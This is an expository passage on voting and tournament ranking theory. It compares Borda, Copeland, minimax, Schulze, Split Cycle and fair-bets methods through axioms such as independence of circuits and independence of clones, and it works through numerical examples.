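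The result for choice rules parallels the one for tournaments. Bouyssou proves that selecting the alternatives with the highest net flow is the smallest rule that is neutral, monotonic and independent of circuits, and the only one if we require strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity is more demanding here than in a tournament, because even an improvement of 0.001 must break a tie. It excludes any rule that treats small differences as ties, such as selecting every alternative within 0.1 of the highest net flow.

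### Copeland's rule and Borda's rule

If every strength is 0 or 1, an alternative's net flow is its number of victories minus defeats, so the theorem gives Copeland's rule. If R(x, y) is the share of voters who prefer x to y, the theorem gives the rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781. Under Borda's rule, a candidate gets one point from each ballot for every candidate ranked below it, so its total is the number of voters who prefer it to each rival, summed over all rivals.

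We can also calculate Borda's ranking from the margins. With n voters and q candidates, the sum of a candidate's margins, counting defeats as negative, equals twice its Borda score minus n(q − 1). For the three ballots behind the four-alternative example, this gives:

| Candidate | Victories | Borda score | Sum of margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 5 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |
| b | 2 | 6 | −1 + 3 + 1 = 3 |
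| c | 1 | 3 | −1 − 3 + 1 = −3 |
| d | 1 | 4 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |

Copeland's rule selects a and b. Borda's rule selects only b, mainly because all three voters prefer b to c. Both rules satisfy the same axioms, stated in terms of victories for Copeland's rule and votes for Borda's.

### The conflict with Condorcet

Suppose a beats b by 1 and c by 1, and b beats c by 3. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner. But the margins of a add up to 1 + 1 = 2, and those of b to −1 + 3 = 2, so a and b tie under Borda's rule.

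Every neutral rule that is independent of circuits has to treat a and b alike here. We add 2 to the margins along the circuit a, c, b, that is, to a's margin over c, c's over b, and b's over a:

| | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 1 | −1 |
| a against c | 1 | 3 |
| b against c | 3 | 1 |
| Net flows of a, b, c | 2, 2, −4 | 2, 2, −4 |
| Condorcet winner | a | b |

The result is the original with the names a and b swapped. Independence of circuits requires the same winners in both columns, and neutrality requires a and b to trade places, so either both win or neither does. Therefore, no neutral, circuit-independent rule can always select the Condorcet winner alone.

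Goto and Nakada (2026) show in *Recursive Borda Aggregation* that three voters are enough to produce these margins. In the original, two voters have the ballot a, b, c and one has b, c, a.

The conflict can be sharper with five voters. If three have the ballot a, b, c and two have b, c, a, a majority ranks a first, but b has 7 Borda points to a's 6. A neutral, monotonic, circuit-independent rule must then select b, and if it is strongly monotonic, it must select b alone.

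A tournament without margins has no such conflict. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so it belongs to no cycle, and reversing cycles cannot affect its victories. When a tournament has margins, we can add to those along a circuit that runs against some of the results, such as a, c, b, and this can turn a narrow victory into a defeat.

Copeland's rule therefore fails independence of circuits when we apply the axiom to margins, since its winner changes from a to b. So do three well-known rules that use margins:

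- **Minimax** selects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. A Condorcet winner has no defeat at all.
- **The Schulze rule** looks for chains of victories from x to y and measures each chain by its smallest margin. According to Goto, Nakada and Fujishige (2026), in *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set*, x wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. No chain leads to a Condorcet winner.
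- **Split Cycle** discards the victories with the smallest margin in each cycle, and selects the candidates that none of the remaining victories defeat. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2022), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle*, use as an axiom that a victory outside all cycles always counts, which covers every victory of a Condorcet winner.

Goto and Nakada use a decomposition by Zwicker to show where the conflict comes from. Any set of margins is the sum of a part that follows from the net flows and a part made up of circuits. With q candidates, the first part gives x a margin over y equal to x's net flow minus y's, divided by q. In the example, this margin is 0 between a and b, and 2 for each of them over c. The second part is a circuit in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by 1. a is the Condorcet winner only because of this circuit, and the change reverses it.

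Bouyssou warns that net flow treats strengths as quantities, so it suits only data in which differences between strengths are meaningful. In the three-voter example, a beats both b and c by 2/3 to 1/3, and b beats c by 1 to 0. Cubing all the strengths preserves their order but moves b ahead of a, with a net flow of 20/27 to a's 14/27. Replacing 1/3 by 0.1 and 2/3 by 0.9 also preserves the order, but puts a ahead by 1.6 to 0.2.

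### Why use only the margins?

Minimax, the Schulze rule and Split Cycle violate only the part of the axiom about circuits of length three. If we use numbers of voters as strengths, the part about circuits of length two requires a rule to depend only on margins, as all three do.

Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, show that when all voters rank all candidates without ties, a rule depends only on margins exactly when it satisfies two conditions. Neutral Reversal requires the result to stay the same when two voters with exactly opposite rankings join the election. Such a pair adds one vote to each side of every match. Preferential Equality requires that if two voters both rank x immediately above y, swapping x and y on one voter's ballot has the same effect on the result as swapping them on the other's.

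Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, violates Preferential Equality. Ding and colleagues give an example with a Democrat D, a moderate Republican M and a more extreme Republican R:

| Share of voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 37% | D, M, R |
| 3% | D, R, M |
| 32% | R, M, D |
| 28% | M, R, D |

M is eliminated first, and R then beats D. If the 3% in the second row swap R and M, R still wins. But if 3% from the third row make the same swap, R is eliminated with only 29% of first places, and M beats D. Ding and colleagues found groups with unequal influence of this kind in at least 17% of a set of American elections where no candidate had a majority of first places.

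For an even number of voters, the proof of the theorem replaces the original voters two at a time, swapping neighbors until one ballot is the reverse of the other. For each swap of x and y, it adds two voters with opposite ballots and has one of them make the opposite swap, so the result does not change, by Preferential Equality. Once the two original ballots are opposites, the proof removes them. Only pairs of the kind McGarvey used remain, and after further opposite ballots cancel, the number of these pairs depends only on the margins.

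Both conditions are open to dispute. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that one might see a pair of opposite ballots as support for the candidates ranked in the middle, who divide the two voters less. And if voters typically care much more about their first choice than about the order of the rest, equal swaps may not deserve equal weight.

The choice of measure matters more when voters can leave candidates unranked. One version of minimax measures a defeat by the number of votes for the winning side instead of the margin. A 4–2 victory then counts for more than a 2–0 victory, although adding two pairs of opposite ballots turns 2–0 into 4–2. In the 2007 election in Glasgow's Govan ward, minimax selects Dornan if it uses margins and Flanagan if it uses winning votes. Among about 6,000 online polls without a Condorcet winner, the two versions disagreed in 9%.

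### When the last player drops out

When a ranking method ignores circuits, disqualifying the last-placed player can reverse the order of all the others. Chèze and Fieux (2025) construct such a competition in *The Inversion Paradox and Ranking Methods in Tournaments*.

Five players, numbered 1 to 5, meet in eleven rounds, and in each round every pair plays once. In one round, the results follow the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, with each player beating all those after it. The other ten rounds use each of these orders twice:

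- 5, 4, 3, 2, 1
- 4, 3, 2, 1, 5
- 3, 2, 1, 5, 4
- 2, 1, 5, 4, 3
- 1, 5, 4, 3, 2

Every player occupies each position equally often in these ten rounds and so wins 20 matches, which leaves the remaining round to decide the ranking. If we remove player 5, the first two orders in the list both become 4, 3, 2, 1. One of them completes a balanced set with the other three orders, but the second is left over. Since each order occurs twice, the leftover order accounts for two rounds, which outweigh the single round with the order 1, 2, 3, 4.

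| Player | Wins with player 5 | Wins without player 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 15 |
| 2 | 23 | 16 |
| 3 | 22 | 17 |
| 4 | 21 | 18 |
| 5 | 20 | – |

Chèze and Fieux prove that this can happen under any ranking rule with three properties. First, the rule must rank players in the expected order when the results follow a straight order. Second, adding a balanced set of rotated orders must not change its ranking, a condition they relate to Bouyssou's independence of circuits. Third, if we repeat one set of results often enough and combine it with any other results, the rule must still give the repeated set's ranking, provided that ranking has no ties. Borda's rule has all three properties, as do the Massey and Colley methods for rating American college football teams.

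A rule can depend on circuits and still produce the paradox. A version of the Markov rule ranks player 2 ahead of player 1 in this competition, so the balanced rounds affect it, but removing player 5 still reverses its order.

### Borda scores in several rounds

Another way to use Borda scores is to eliminate low-scoring candidates and recalculate the scores. Baldwin's rule removes the candidates with the lowest score in each round, and Nanson's removes everyone whose score is average or below. If all the remaining candidates have the same score, they tie.

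Both rules elect any Condorcet winner. Its margins against the remaining candidates are all positive, and all the candidates' total margins add up to zero, so its score is always above average. Goto and Nakada prove that a rule of this type always elects the Condorcet winner if and only if it never eliminates a candidate with an above-average score. In the three-alternative example, both rules remove c, and a then beats b.

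Goto and Nakada derive such rules from weaker versions of the axioms that Peyton Young used to characterize Borda's rule in 1974. One of Young's axioms, cancellation, requires all candidates to tie if every margin is zero. Cancellation, neutrality and a condition on combining electorates together imply that circuits cannot affect who finishes last. Cancellation alone seems much weaker than independence of circuits, which also covers cycles with large margins.

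To see why, take an electorate in which x, y and z form a cycle with equal margins and all other margins are zero. By neutrality, either all three finish last or none do. Swapping the names x and y therefore reverses the cycle without changing who finishes last. If we combine this electorate with the reversed one, all margins are zero, so by cancellation everyone is level. By the condition on combining electorates, two electorates with the same last-placed candidates keep them when combined, so everyone must have been level in each. By the same condition, adding an electorate in which everyone is level does not change who finishes last, so adding a cycle doesn't either.

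This applies to each elimination but not to the whole procedure. After c is eliminated in the three-alternative example, the circuit no longer balances, and the match between a and b decides the winner. Goto and Nakada show that, for the same reason, no rule of this type satisfies Young's full consistency axiom, which requires any comparison that two electorates agree on to hold when they combine.

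The city of Marquette, Michigan, once used a rule of this kind, but repealed it in 1933 because the count was too complicated.

### Breaking Copeland ties by margin

The main attraction of Holliday's proposed method for elections with four finalists, such as Alaska's, is also its simplicity. It is Copeland's rule with margins as a tie-breaker, so the candidate with the most victories wins, and if several tie, the one with the smallest defeat wins.

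Holliday shows that for up to four candidates, if no two matches have the same margin, five axioms single out this method:

- **Proximity to Condorcet:** if improving one of x's margins by some amount would make x the Condorcet winner, but improving all of y's margins by that amount would not do the same for y, then y is not the only winner.
- **Independence of irrelevant defeats:** changing a match that involves neither x nor y cannot move the victory from x to y. This adapts Rubinstein's axiom to choice rules.
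- **Win monotonicity:** the winner stays the same if one of its victories and one of a rival's victories over a third candidate grow by the same amount.
- **Win dominance:** y cannot be the only winner if x beats y and also beats everyone y beats, by at least as much.
- **Rare ties:** if all margins differ, there is only one winner.

Copeland's rule violates only the last axiom, and minimax violates only win dominance. For example, if a, b and c form a cycle with margins of about 30 and each beats d by about 10, minimax selects d even though it lost every match.

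The first axiom is meant to leave some cases open. If x has one defeat, by 6, and y has two, by 4 and 2, Copeland's rule favors x and minimax favors y. The axiom does not apply here, because an improvement large enough to remove x's defeat in one match would remove both of y's defeats if it applied to all of y's matches.

Suppose that in the four-alternative example, a beats b by 1, d beats a by 3, b beats d by 5, and the other margins are larger and all different. Both a and b have two victories, and b wins because its defeat is smaller. Letting the match between the tied candidates decide would elect a instead. But if d beat c instead of losing to it, a, b and d would have two victories each and form a cycle. Holliday's variant of the method, which settles such cycles by the smallest defeat, would then elect b, so the winner would change from a to b because of a match in which neither took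 part.

With the original three ballots, b beats c by 3 and every other margin is 1, so the method cannot separate a and b. The other rules give a range of answers:

| Rule | Winners |
|---|---|
| Copeland | a, b |
| Holliday's method | a, b |
| Borda | b |
| Minimax, Schulze, Split Cycle | a, b, d |
| Baldwin | a, b, d |
| Nanson | a |

Five candidates can all have two defeats each, so a tiebreaker could compare either their smallest defeats or their largest. Holliday compares the smallest, because reversing that one result would put a candidate ahead of the others it had tied with. He adds two more axioms to characterize the method for five candidates. One of them, immunity to spoilers, requires that if x would win without a new candidate, x still wins when the new candidate joins, provided that the new candidate loses to x and does not win the election.

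## Whether the direction of a cycle should matter

Independence under cycle reversal is the hardest of the three axioms to justify. The usual argument is that all members of a cycle are in the same position, since each beats the next one and loses to the one before. The direction of the cycle therefore seems to be no evidence of which member is better, and if so, reversing it should not change the winners.

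### Cycles as noise

The mathematician Donald Saari makes this argument about ballots. Suppose three voters have the ballots x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y. Each alternative comes first once, second once and third once, so Saari says that "no candidate has an advantage over any other candidate" (quoted in Risse 2005, *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*). He concludes that these voters could leave the election without affecting the result.

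Yet the majorities form a cycle, and Saari blames pairwise comparison for this. The votes on each pair would be the same if one voter had the ballot x-y-z, another had z-y-x, and the third preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. A rule that uses only pairwise votes cannot distinguish three consistent voters from a group with an inconsistent one. Saari (2006) notes in *Which is better* that Borda's rule would cancel even the inconsistent voter's preferences and leave a tie.

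Zwicker (1991), in *The voters’ paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, provides the algebra by separating net flows from circuits, as described in the previous section. If every victory has a margin of 1, the four-alternative example splits as follows:

| Victory | Margin | Part from net flows | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a over c | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b over c | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
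| b over d | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| c over d | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| d over a | 1 | −1/2 | 3/2 |

The cyclic part is the sum of the tournament's three cycles, each multiplied by 1/2. Removing it leaves a and b tied, each ahead of c and d by 1/2, and this ranking is the same as the ranking by score. Reversing a cycle changes only the cyclic part.

Saari (2014), in *A New Way to Analyze Paired Comparison Rules*, describes cyclic effects as noise, and later work by Saari calls the cyclic part "error" and the other part "desired". These names presuppose that the cycles carry no information. But Zwicker points out that even one voter's ballot has a cyclic part. The ballot x-y-z combines leads of 2/3 for x over y, 2/3 for y over z and 4/3 for x over z with a cycle of strength 1/3 from x to y to z and back to x. If the cyclic part is an error, then every consistent ranking of three alternatives contains an error.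 Zwicker uses the decomposition to explain how majority cycles arise and leaves normative conclusions to a later paper.

Ignoring cycles also makes some calculations easier. Zwicker (2018) considers the problem of sorting alternatives into three or more ordered groups that fit the margins as well as possible. This problem can be solved in polynomial time if the margins have no cyclic part, but it is NP-complete if they are purely cyclic.

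### What the direction can reveal

The members of a cycle may be alike within the cycle but have different results against outsiders. If every outsider either beats all three members of a three-way cycle or loses to all three, neutrality requires the three to win or lose together. Swapping the names of two members then reverses the cycle, so the reversal cannot change the winners under any neutral rule. For three-way cycles, the axiom therefore adds something to neutrality only when an outsider beats some members and loses to others.

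This happens in the four-alternative example with the cycle a, c, d, because b loses to a but beats c and d. Within the cycle, c beats d and loses to a. After the reversal, c beats a, which has two victories, and loses to d, which has one. The direction of the cycle thus determines whether c or d beats a, the cycle's strongest member.

Whether this tells us anything about strength depends on how upsets happen. In the Bradley–Terry model, a player of strength r beats a player of strength s with probability r/(r + s). Elo's chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale. Another model, which goes back to Condorcet, assumes that the better side wins every match with the same probability, however large the difference. Suppose that x is better than y, and y is better than z:

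| Model | x beats y, y beats z, z beats x | The reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths 3, 2 and 1 | 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 0.1 | 2/5 × 1/3 × 3/4 = 0.1 |
| Better player wins 60% of the time | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 |

In the first model, both directions of a cycle of three are equally likely whatever the strengths. Each member wins one match, so the numerator is the product of the three strengths either way, and the denominators are the same. If the strengths differ, one direction has a single upset, by the weakest player over the strongest, and the other has two upsets between players closer in strength. Given the strengths, the probability of a whole tournament depends only on the scores, so the direction of a cycle is no evidence about strength. Among models where the chance of winning depends continuously on the difference between two ratings, only Elo's formula, with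 any choice of scale, always makes the two directions equally likely.

In the second model, a cycle's direction is evidence, because one direction requires one upset and the other requires two. Slater's rule uses the orderings with the fewest upsets, which are the most likely ones. But the most likely ordering need not start with the alternative most likely to be best. Risse reports Peyton Young's result that if the better side wins only slightly more than half the time, the alternative most likely to be best is the one with the highest Borda score. With only one vote on each pair, that alternative is a Copeland winner.

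Risse makes a similar distinction in his reply to Saari. Removing the ballots x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y does not affect the relative standing of the alternatives, but it takes two votes from one side of every pair and only one from the other. Someone who wants to measure each alternative's support can accept this, but it matters to someone looking for the ordering with the most support. The orderings x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y each agree with two of the cycle's three results, while the reverse orderings each agree with only one. Risse argues that both aims are reasonable and that neither side can refute the other with an axiom that follows from its own aim. For tournaments, the corresponding disagreement is between Copeland's rule and Slater's.

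There is also some evidence that cycles are more than noise. Singh and Davidov (2024) developed a statistical method that identifies cyclic patterns in paired comparisons, and they report that it ranks and predicts better than existing methods, including for betting. A defender of scores can accept this, because knowing that rock beats scissors helps predict their next match but doesn't make rock the better choice overall.

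### Covered alternatives

In the four-alternative example, c and d each beat one other alternative, but b covers c and nothing covers d. A neutral rule that ignores the direction of cycles must still select both c and d or neither.

Moulin characterizes the uncovered set with an axiom, called expansion, that gives a reason to select d. Expansion applies to rules that also choose from subsets, using only the results within each subset. It requires an alternative chosen from each of two sets to be chosen from their union. A neutral rule chooses d from {a, b, d} and from {a, c, d}, because each set forms a cycle. If the rule also satisfies expansion, it must choose d from all four alternatives.

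No such argument works for c, which cannot reach b in two steps. Moulin proves that every neutral rule that satisfies expansion and selects only the Condorcet winner when there is one must select all the uncovered alternatives. If the rule also ignores the direction of cycles, it must select c along with d, and therefore all four alternatives, even though every voter in the original election prefers b to c.

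Copeland's rule avoids this by selecting neither c nor d. It never selects a covered alternative, because an alternative that covers another has more victories. It does violate expansion, since d wins among a, c and d but not once b is added. This is defensible, because b loses to a but beats both c and d, so adding it provides new evidence against d. The objection is more serious for ranking by score, which must rank c and d equally although b covers only c.

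### Losing to every serious rival

In Moulin's tournament of thirteen alternatives from the first section, the only Copeland winner loses to its three strong rivals. The full results are as follows, with the nine weak alternatives in three groups of three:

| Alternative | Beats | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a | all nine weak alternatives | 9 |
| b | a, c, groups 2 and 3 | 8 |
| c | a, d, groups 1 and 3 | 8 |
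| d | a, b, groups 1 and 2 | 8 |
| Each member of group 1 | b, group 2, one member of its own group | 5 |
| Each member of group 2 | c, group 3, one member of its own group | 5 |
| Each member of group 3 | d, group 1, one member of its own group | 5 |

Here d covers group 1, b covers group 2 and c covers group 3.

Reversing cycles can make a look like a much better choice. Let p be a member of group 1. We can reverse the cycle in which a beats p, p beats b, and b beats a, so that a beats b and loses to p. We can do the same with c and a member of group 2, and with d and a member of group 3. In the resulting tournament, a beats all three strong rivals and loses to three weak alternatives instead. Anyone who would choose a alone here but not in the original tournament rejects the axiom.

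A defender of scores can point out that the reversals also improve the rivals' records against weak opponents. In the original tournament, b, c and d each lose to three weak alternatives and one strong one, while a loses to no weak alternative. Each side's record has a flaw that the other's lacks, and a has one more victory than each rival.

Moulin's limit of twelve alternatives, mentioned in the first section, guarantees only that at least one Copeland winner belongs to the top cycle of the uncovered set. Every Copeland winner belongs to it when there are nine or fewer alternatives, but with ten, one can lie outside it. In Moulin's example of this, four strong alternatives have six victories each, and one of them loses to the other three.

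Counting defeats explains these numbers. Suppose the top cycle of the uncovered set consists of three alternatives, and a Copeland winner a lies outside it. All three rivals beat a, so if there are p other alternatives, a has at most p victories. Each rival beats a and one other rival, so to have no more victories than a, each must lose to at least two of the p others. The three rivals together therefore have at least six such defeats. If p is at most 5, some alternative x among the p others must beat at least two of the rivals.

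If x were uncovered, it would be in the top cycle of the uncovered set, because it beats a rival. So x is covered, and some uncovered alternative beats everything that x beats, including those two rivals. This alternative must belong to the top cycle, so it is the third rival. This is a contradiction, because each rival beats only one of the others. If no rival is a Copeland winner, each must lose to at least three of the p others, and the same argument works for p up to 8. Adding the four strong alternatives gives the limits of nine and twelve. Moulin deals separately with top cycles of more than three alternatives.

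He finds it much more appealing to look for the orderings closest to the tournament, as Slater's rule does. He also prefers the sophisticated agenda algorithm. Banks proved that this algorithm always ends in the top cycle of the uncovered set, so it cannot select a here.

### Groups of similar alternatives

Moulin's eight-alternative example, which showed that no voting tree always selects a Copeland winner, raises another problem. We can build it from the four-alternative example by replacing a with five alternatives that, like a, beat b and c and lose to d. Voting theorists call such alternatives clones because every other alternative has the same result against all of them. They might be five versions of the same bill.

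| | Clones in a straight order | Each clone beats two others |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score among the clones | 6 | 4 |
| b | 2 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 1 |
| d | 5 | 5 |
| Copeland winner | the top clone | d |

The winner changes from a clone to d, although only matches between clones have changed. When there was only one version of a, d had one of the lowest scores. It can now win because it beats five versions of the same bill.

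Tideman's independence of clones rules this out by requiring that replacing an alternative with clones never change whether another alternative wins. Copeland's rule is not the only one that conflicts with this condition. Every neutral, monotonic rule that ignores the direction of cycles selects all the Copeland winners, so it must select d when each clone beats two others. If it also satisfies independence of clones, it must select d from the original example too. Since the other three alternatives have at least as many victories as d, it must select all four, as the top cycle does.

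Holliday and Pacuit note that Borda's rule also violates independence of clones, while Split Cycle satisfies it. They think cycles should make us more cautious about saying that one candidate defeats another. If all margins are equal, Split Cycle discards every victory that belongs to a cycle, and the undefeated alternatives are then the top cycle. So Split Cycle also ignores the direction of cycles in this case, but it can leave many winners.

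Risse reports that the philosopher Michael Dummett defended Borda's rule against a related objection. Dummett regarded the number of options a voter ranks between two others as a rough measure of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. New options make this measure finer, so it is natural for them to change the result. A defender of Copeland's rule can similarly say that each additional opponent provides more evidence. This argument is convincing in sport, where beating five players from the same club takes five victories, but much less so in a legislature where anyone can propose another version of a bill.

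### Should beating strong opponents count for more?

The fair-bets method gives more credit for victories over strong opponents. Slutzki and Volij (2002), in *Scoring of Web Pages and Tournaments*, explain it with bets on players. A bet on x pays the value of each opponent that x beats and costs x's own value for each of x's defeats. The values are fair if every bet breaks even:

value of x × number of x's defeats = sum of the values of the players x beats.

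If every player can reach every other along a chain of victories, this determines the values up to a common factor. In the four-alternative example they are:

| Player | Value | Cost of defeats | Gain from victories |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| b | 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| c | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |
| d | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 |

Although c and d have one victory each, d's value is twice c's because d beat a. The values are proportional to the Markov rule's shares of 40%, 30%, 10% and 20%. The two methods always agree in such tournaments because, in the long run, each player gains the table as often as it loses it, which gives the same equation.

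For each player other than x, we choose one opponent that beat it. The value of x is also proportional to the number of ways to do this so that, from any starting player, moving repeatedly to the chosen opponent leads to x. For c there is only one way, which uses b's loss to a, a's loss to d, and d's loss to c.

Slutzki and Volij show that fair bets is the only method that satisfies three axioms:

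- **Uniformity:** if all players have the same number of victories and the same number of defeats, they all get the same value.
- **Inverse proportionality to losses:** if we multiply a player's defeats against every opponent by some number, we divide its value relative to each other player by that number.
- **Neutrality**, in a different sense from the one used so far: if all players have the same numbers of victories and defeats and equal values, their values stay equal when some pairs play extra matches and split them evenly.

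The proof multiplies each player's defeats by its fair-bets value. In the example, d then beats a four times, a beats b three times, b and c each beat d twice, and a and b each beat c once. Every player has as many victories as defeats: four for a, three for b, two for c and four for d. Adding evenly split matches, with half-victories where necessary, gives all players the same totals, so uniformity requires equal values. By the third axiom, the values are still equal without the extra matches. Inverse proportionality then gives the original values of 4, 3, 1 and 2 for a, b, c and d.

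These axioms alone give no reason to reject scores in a single round robin. Multiplying a player's defeats produces a competition in which some pairs meet more often than others, so inverse proportionality never relates two ordinary tournaments. Uniformity applies to ordinary tournaments, but scores also satisfy it.

Slutzki and Volij characterize fair bets by two other axioms. With two players, the values must be in the same ratio as the victories. With more, removing a player must preserve the ratios between the others' values, provided that we share the removed player's victories among those who beat it. For instance, if we remove c, a and b each get half of its victory over d, and the values of a, b and d are still 4, 3 and 2.

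A scoring method can give too much credit for beating strong opponents. Multiplying each player's fair-bets value by their number of defeats gives what Slutzki and Volij call the invariant scores, which are 4 for a, 3 for b, 2 for c and 4 for d. So d ties with a despite having only one victory. Slutzki and Volij recommend invariant scores for web pages, where a page loses nothing by linking to another, and fair bets for tournaments.

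### The same field

Against all such methods, defenders of scores argue that everyone in a complete round robin has met the same field, so there is no difference in schedules to correct. Csató's impossibility theorem shows how much harder the problem becomes when players have met different opponents.

Brozos-Vázquez, Campo-Cabana and colleagues (2006), in *Ranking Participants in Tournaments by means of Rating Functions*, give a method that does correct for opponents. A player's rating is the average rating of its opponents plus a correction that increases with its share of points. In a round robin with n players, x and y have the same opponents except each other. The averages of their opponents' ratings therefore differ by the rating of y minus that of x, divided by n − 1. Solving for the difference in ratings gives

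rating of x − rating of y = (n − 1)/n × (correction for x − correction for y).

So the player with more points has the higher rating. The paper also cites a 1985 result by Stob that, under quite general assumptions, methods based on Zermelo's statistical approach rank players in a round robin by score.

But players who have met the same opponents may have beaten different ones. Fair bets credits a player with the value of each opponent it beats and deducts the player's own value for each defeat, whoever the opponent was. We can reverse these roles by giving each player a penalty such that its penalty times its number of victories equals the sum of the penalties of the players who beat it. Defeats by weak opponents then count for more, while all victories count the same.

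| Player | Score | Fair-bets value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| d | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Fair bets gives the order a, b, d, c, but ranking from the lowest penalty to the highest gives b, a, c, d, so the two methods break both ties in opposite ways. Although a beat stronger opponents than b did, it lost only to d, while b lost only to a.

Reversing the cycle a, c, d replaces c's victory over d with a victory over a, and its defeat by a with a defeat by d. This raises c's fair-bets value from 1 to 2, but also raises its penalty from 3 to 4. Under Copeland's rule, the better victory and the worse defeat cancel out.
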